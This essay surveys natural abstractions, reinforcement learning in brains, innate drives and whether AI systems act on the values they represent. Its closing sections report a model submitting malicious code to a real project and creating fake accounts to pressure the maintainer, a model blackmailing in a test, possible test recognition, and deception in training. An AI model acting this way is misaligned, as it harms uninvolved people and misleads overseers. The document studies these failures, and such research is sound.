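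This is evidence that a learner can come to represent others without human descriptions, and it is better evidence than anything from language models. It also supports the objection that a system's concepts depend on its goals, since the networks learned about their partners mostly when they could use the information. However, speed is neither a goal nor a belief, and a cook can learn that one oven is slower than another without regarding either as an agent.

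Researchers could use the icy strip in a stricter test. They would train a learner to predict what happens next in a simulated world that contains both mice and clockwork toys, without giving it human text or asking it about goals. The learner would then see an unfamiliar mouse and an unfamiliar toy that both head right. The researchers would move the cheese to the left, and the learner would see the mouse switch sides while the toy carries on. They would then put the cheese back, wait for the mouse to return to its old habit, and change the ice so that it usually causes a slip. A learner with the concept of an agent should predict that the mouse, once it has had time to adapt, will switch again and the toy won't. A learner that had only memorised how mice respond to moved cheese would have no basis for this prediction.

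Interventions like those on language models could then show whether the learner uses a representation of the goal. If it does, copying the learner's activity from an episode with a cheese-seeking mouse into one with a water-seeking mouse should make it predict that the mouse will search for cheese. To test whether the learner also represents beliefs, the researchers could move the cheese while the mouse is away and check whether the learner treats the mouse's outdated belief differently from an outdated photograph.

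To test for convergence, the designers would repeat the experiment with learners that have different senses, architectures and rewards, including some that gain little from predicting mice. The world would also need plenty of other things to predict, or the designers would have made agents the only concept worth learning. If learners with dissimilar low-level circuits still separated the mice from the toys, they would have converged on the concept even though their circuits differed. Similar circuits would be weak evidence of shared concepts if learners with nearly identical ones separated the mice from the toys only when rewarded for dealing with mice.

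## Human values

An AI system could form accurate concepts of people, promises and pain without caring about any of them. Wentworth therefore separates human values from their inputs, which are the things people value. Someone who wants to save a forest cares about the trees, not the exact positions of their molecules, so the inputs are mostly high-level things. Wentworth has given at least an 85% probability that these inputs are natural abstractions. He is agnostic about whether values themselves are, mainly because they vary so much between distant cultures. Two societies can share the concepts of cousin and marriage even if one encourages cousins to marry and the other forbids it.

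The theory of natural latents suggests a similar division. If the parts of the world are groups of people, an observer could learn from almost any group that humans dislike pain and care about their children, but could not learn from one society whether another allows cousins to marry. A natural latent over all groups would therefore contain the values people share and leave out much of what they disagree about. If the parts are one person's choices on different days, the latent is closer to that person's own values, which any system that deals with the person has reason to learn.

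Wentworth thinks niceness and cooperation are more likely to be natural abstractions than human values as a whole. But he accepts that these two may be natural only in an environment made up mainly of human minds.

### Alignment by default

Wentworth's 2020 essay *Alignment By Default* describes how ordinary training might produce an AI system that pursues human values. The argument has two main steps:

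1. A network trained to predict the world has to predict people, so it learns what they want. Wentworth gave a 70% chance that such networks would end up with a simple embedding of human values, such as a single direction in their activity.
2. Developers then train the network on data about what people want. Using its existing representation of human values is an easy way to do well, so the network may adopt that representation as its goal. Wentworth gave this a 10–20% chance, assuming that step 1 succeeds.

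Multiplying the two gives 7–14%, and Wentworth's overall estimate was about 10%. He halved that estimate for the long term, because an aligned system would also have to align its successors.

The second step is unlikely because data about what people want is only a proxy for it. Suppose people rate 1,000 answers, 50 of which fool them in a predictable way. A network optimising for what people value will agree with 950 of the ratings, while one optimising for raters' approval can agree with all 1,000, so training favours the second. If the 50 errors were random, neither network could predict them and the second would have no advantage. The data therefore has to be good enough for a network to learn human values from it, but too noisy for the network to learn how people produced it. Wentworth acknowledges that there may be no data that meets both conditions. The failure he most expected was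 deception, in which developers keep the systems that look aligned, whether or not they are.

He later said that the 70% was meant for the inputs to human values, together with the natural abstraction hypothesis, and that he had explained this badly in the essay. This is the estimate he raised to at least 85%. The correction weakens the first step, because a network that represents honesty and kindness but not how much people care about each has no ready-made set of values for the second step to use.

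### Dopamine and prediction errors

The best-known similarity between brains and AI systems in this area concerns how they learn what is worth pursuing. Temporal-difference learning is a method in which a learner estimates how much reward will follow each situation and corrects the estimate as events unfold. Each correction depends on a prediction error:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

V(s) is the estimated value of the current situation, r is the reward received in moving to the next situation, and V(s′) is the estimated value of that next situation. The discount factor γ, usually just below 1, makes later rewards count for less. The learner then adds αδ to V(s), where α is the learning rate.

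Imagine a thirsty monkey that hears a tone, sees a light and then receives juice worth 1 unit of reward. Let γ be 0.9 and α be 0.5, and let all values start at 0. The tone comes at unpredictable times, so the value of waiting for it stays near 0. The table shows the prediction error at each step.

| | Tone sounds | Light comes on | Juice is due |
|---|---|---|---|
| First trial | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Second trial | 0 | 0.45 | 0.5 |
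| After long training | 0.81 | 0 | 0 |
| After long training, juice withheld | 0.81 | 0 | −1 |

The first taste of juice raises the light's value to 0.5, so on the second trial the light's arrival is better than expected. With more training, the light's value reaches 1 and the tone's reaches 0.9. After that, only the tone is surprising, unless the juice fails to arrive.

Dopamine neurons in the midbrain behave much like the error signal in temporal-difference learning. In the 1990s Wolfram Schultz and colleagues found that the neurons' bursts of activity moved from the reward to the cue that predicted it, and that their activity dipped when an expected reward did not come. *Temporal-Difference Reinforcement Learning with Distributed Representations* (Kurth-Nelson and Redish, 2009) likewise reports that the error signal in its model matches dopamine recordings from standard conditioning experiments.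 The similarity did not arise entirely independently, because Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto developed temporal-difference learning partly from theories of animal conditioning.

The distributional version of the method is a better example of convergence. AI researchers introduced it in 2017 to improve programs that play video games, and Will Dabney and colleagues (2020) later looked for it in the brain. The learner keeps many estimates of reward, some optimistic and some pessimistic, instead of a single estimate of the average. Each estimate has one learning rate for good surprises (α⁺) and another for bad ones (α⁻), as in the models in *Striatal Gradient in Value-Decay Explains Regional Differences in Dopamine Patterns*.

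If a reward is equally likely to be 0 or 10, an estimate settles around

V = 10α⁺ / (α⁺ + α⁻)

The estimate settles at 5 if α⁺ and α⁻ are equal, at 7.5 if α⁺ is three times α⁻, and at 2.5 if α⁻ is three times α⁺. If the reward were always 5, all three estimates would settle at 5. The learner can therefore use the spread of the estimates to judge how uncertain the reward is.

Dabney and colleagues analysed recordings from dopamine neurons in mice that received unpredictable amounts of water. Some neurons signalled that an amount was better than expected while others signalled that the same amount was worse, as distributional reinforcement learning predicts. *Distributional reinforcement learning in prefrontal cortex* (2024) reports a similar pattern in single neurons of the primate anterior cingulate cortex, including consistent differences in how fast they learned from better and worse outcomes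 than expected.

But the reward r enters the formula as a plain number. If an animal loved bitter quinine, a trial with quinine would produce the same table as the trial with juice, and so would a trial rewarded with points in a video game or success in a fight. The rule is useful to almost any learner that has to work for delayed rewards, whatever those rewards are, so we would expect to find it in brains and AI systems whether or not they have the same values. Finding it in both is therefore almost no evidence that they do.

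According to *Putting desire on a budget*, neuroscientists also disagree about whether dopamine drives learning about what is valuable or controls how strongly values already learned affect behaviour. On either view, something else has to determine what counts as a reward.

### Attractors for aggression and mating

The hypothalamus, a region deep in every vertebrate brain, is closer to the source of these rewards. It governs innate behaviours such as mating and fighting. *An approximate line attractor in the hypothalamus encodes an aggressive state* (Nair, Karigo and colleagues, 2023) analysed recordings from six male mice as other mice entered their cages. The recorded neurons were in a part of the hypothalamus that can trigger attacks when stimulated. Their combined activity formed an approximate line attractor, which means it could rest at any point along a line and so hold a quantity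 that varies in strength.

Activity along this line faded with a time constant of more than 100 seconds. Ten seconds after an input, at least 90% of its effect would remain, compared with about 14% if the time constant were 5 seconds. Attacks lasted about 5 seconds on average, so the signal persisted between them. On a normalised scale, the signal averaged 0.30 while a mouse sniffed an intruder, 0.66 while it mounted the intruder to assert dominance, and 0.82 while it attacked. The time constant tended to be longer in more aggressive mice.

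The attractor came from a statistical model of the recordings, so the choice of model might have produced it. *Modeling Latent Neural Dynamics with Gaussian Process Switching Linear Dynamical Systems* used a different model to reanalyse the data from one mouse and again found dynamics resembling a line attractor. The neurons could also have been only following a slow signal from elsewhere in the brain.

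*Causal evidence of a line attractor encoding an affective state* (Vinograd, Nair and colleagues, 2024) tested this by stimulating individual neurons. The technique requires holding a mouse's head still, so the mice watched others fight instead of fighting themselves. About 70% of the neurons that contributed to the attractor during a fight also did so when a mouse watched one. After removing the fighters, the researchers used light to activate five of the neurons that contributed most. Each two-second pulse moved activity further along the line, and much of the increase remained 20 seconds later, although the effect levelled off after the third pulse. When they activated five neurons that pushed activity away from the line, the activity soon returned to near where it had been.

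This is good evidence that the hypothalamus itself can hold the signal, but weaker evidence about what the signal does, because the stimulation caused no obvious change in behaviour. The mice's heads were fixed, so they had little opportunity to show one.

The same part of the hypothalamus also contains a line attractor in female mice, but it tracks mating instead of aggression. Liu, Nair and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding of female mating dynamics by a hypothalamic line attractor*, found that activity rose along the line during mating and was higher in more receptive females. The average time constant was about 111 seconds, similar to that in the aggressive males. The attractor disappeared during the non-receptive phases of the females' hormonal cycle. A researcher who saw only the activity from a fight and from mating would have trouble telling them apart. An attractor can hold the strength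 of a drive, but what the drive is for depends on what raises it and what it leads the animal to do.

Flies are the opposite case, with a similar drive but no known shared mechanism. *Cell type-specific contributions to a persistent aggressive internal state in female Drosophila* reports that stimulating one group of neurons left female flies more prone to aggression for minutes, although those neurons did not stay active. *Comparative neuroanatomy of emotion expression* also describes persistent emotional states of varying strength in invertebrates. Animals could plausibly converge on such states because a rival remains a threat between blows. But this reason does not determine whom an animal treats as a rival. Mice sometimes attack even pups, and *Integration of hunger and hormonal state gates infant-directed aggression* traces this to a combination of hunger and hormones.

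### Innate drives and learned values

Steven Byrnes, who applies neuroscience to AI safety, offers an explanation of why brains might share learning rules and concepts but not values. He divides the brain into two systems. The first, which includes the cortex and the striatum, learns a model of the world almost from scratch. The second, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains innate drives and supplies the first with signals of what is good or bad. An AI could have something like the first system without the second. As Chan and colleagues note, Byrnes has argued that research on natural abstractions does not address the most important obstacles to alignment.

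An experiment by Mike Robinson and Kent Berridge (2013) shows how the two systems can diverge. They taught rats that the appearance of a lever meant a squirt of water as salty as the Dead Sea, and the rats learned to avoid the lever. They then used drugs to give the rats an appetite for salt, which the rats had never had before. The next time the lever appeared, the rats approached and nibbled it, before they had tasted salt in their new state. They still knew that the lever meant salt, but the lever's value to them had reversed. The simplest form of temporal-difference learning can't explain this, because it would change the lever's value only after the rats had experienced the salt as rewarding.

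Byrnes has to explain how innate drives become attached to learned concepts, because the genome cannot specify in advance which cortical neurons will come to represent a friend. He suggests that innate circuits detect simpler signals, such as a face or a voice, and use them to train other circuits that respond to more abstract thoughts. He thinks human kindness and the desire for approval depend on specialised innate drives of this kind, though nobody has yet worked out in detail how they operate.

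Shard theory, which Quintin Pope and Alex Turner set out in 2022, relies less on specialised drives. They argue that general learning and fairly simple innate rewards are enough to produce human values. In one of their examples, a baby drinks juice and the sugar triggers a reward, which strengthens whatever thoughts and movements led to the juice. As the baby's model of the world improves, these tendencies develop into a "shard", a learned influence on decisions that is activated when juice might be available. The child then wants the juice itself rather than the reward. On this theory, adult values are a large collection of such shards, including some for friends and fairness.

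The two accounts agree that the cortex learns mostly from scratch and that rewards shape what people come to want. They differ over how much of human morality requires dedicated innate circuits. Observing ordinary development can't easily settle this, because nearly all children have both human drives and a human upbringing. If Byrnes is right, developers would have to build in something like human social drives to give an AI human-like values, whereas shard theory implies that suitable experiences and simple rewards might be enough.

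Shard theory gives natural abstractions a larger role, because in this theory values form around the concepts in a learner's model of the world. But as with rated answers, the same rewards can fit several concepts. A child whose parents praise her for sharing toys may come to value her friends' happiness, or only the praise. Having both concepts does not determine which one she will value.

Some drives have evolved repeatedly. Parental care, for example, arose separately in several groups of fish and frogs, and it spread because animals that cared for their young left more surviving offspring. That cause doesn't operate when developers train a language model, so these cases don't show that AI systems would develop the same drives. Theorists most expect different minds to share the goals of staying in operation and acquiring resources, because these help with almost any other goal. Convergence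 on those goals could bring AI systems into conflict with people.

### Representing values and acting on them

A system can represent human values without being motivated by them. Suppose two AI systems both predict that one action will cause a person 2 units of distress and another will cause 9. The system that wants to spare the person chooses the first action, and the one that wants to hurt the person chooses the second. Both need the same concept of distress and the same predictions. The natural abstraction hypothesis could be correct about both systems, and we still couldn't use it to determine which one wants to hurt the person.

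Language models represent much about human values and emotions, and some of these representations affect what they do. In 2026, researchers at Anthropic reported that their model Claude Sonnet 4.5 has distinct internal patterns for emotion concepts such as calm and desperation. Strengthening the desperation pattern made the model more likely to use blackmail in a test scenario. These patterns therefore meet the stricter standard for representation, which requires the right kind of effects. However, the model learned about emotions largely from human writing. An influence on behaviour can also be harmful, and acting on a concept of desperation is different from caring whether people are desperate.

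Mantas Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked more directly for values by asking language models to choose between pairs of outcomes. More capable models chose more consistently and had preferences more similar to one another's. This is convergence on something close to values, though overlapping training data could explain it. People would not endorse all of these preferences. One model, for instance, valued human lives differently depending on the person's country.

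A model's stated judgements may also fail to guide its actions, as an incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) shows. In July 2026 the institute gave Anthropic's model Mythos 5 a cybersecurity exercise with internet access. Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real, unrelated software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting the code. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unauthorised actions in nine of 43 runs.

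Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in a simulation. They edited the summary the model used to keep track of its work, adding as many as 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. They then either let the model continue or asked it about the attack. With about four additions, most of the model's answers were that the attack would cause harm and was outside the scope of the exercise. Even with all 16, it continued the attack in every run they observed.

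The researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" to the 16 pieces of information, and the model then attacked in only 3 of 25 runs. This direct instruction changed the model's behaviour far more than the information that a real person would suffer. We would expect the opposite if concern for that person were guiding the model.

The model may not have considered the harm while it was working. Depending on the model, 11% to 57% of attacking runs contained explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. Mythos 5 also found poor reasons to think the maintainer was simulated. In one case it inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although human programmers use such files too. Järviniemi and colleagues call this a form of motivated reasoning, probably in favour of completing the task.

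The evidence is limited because it comes largely from what the models wrote, which may not reflect how they reached their decisions. A model that suspected a simulation might also have acted differently in a real setting. The result depended on the question, too. Six of the seven models often attacked when they said that doing so would harm real people, but the gap was clear in just three when the question was only whether the maintainer was real. The gap does show that a model can apply the concept of harm correctly when asked and still fail to act on it. It doesn't prove that Mythos 5 had no concern for others, since people also do things that they sincerely call wrong.

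Later training may have strengthened the connection. In a separate set of 100 simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outside target in 60% of runs. Its successor, Mythos 5.1, did so in 0.3%, and Opus 5.5, another later model, never did. But the newer models were also much more likely to suspect that someone was testing their alignment, so Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell how much of the improvement came from better values and how much from recognising the test.
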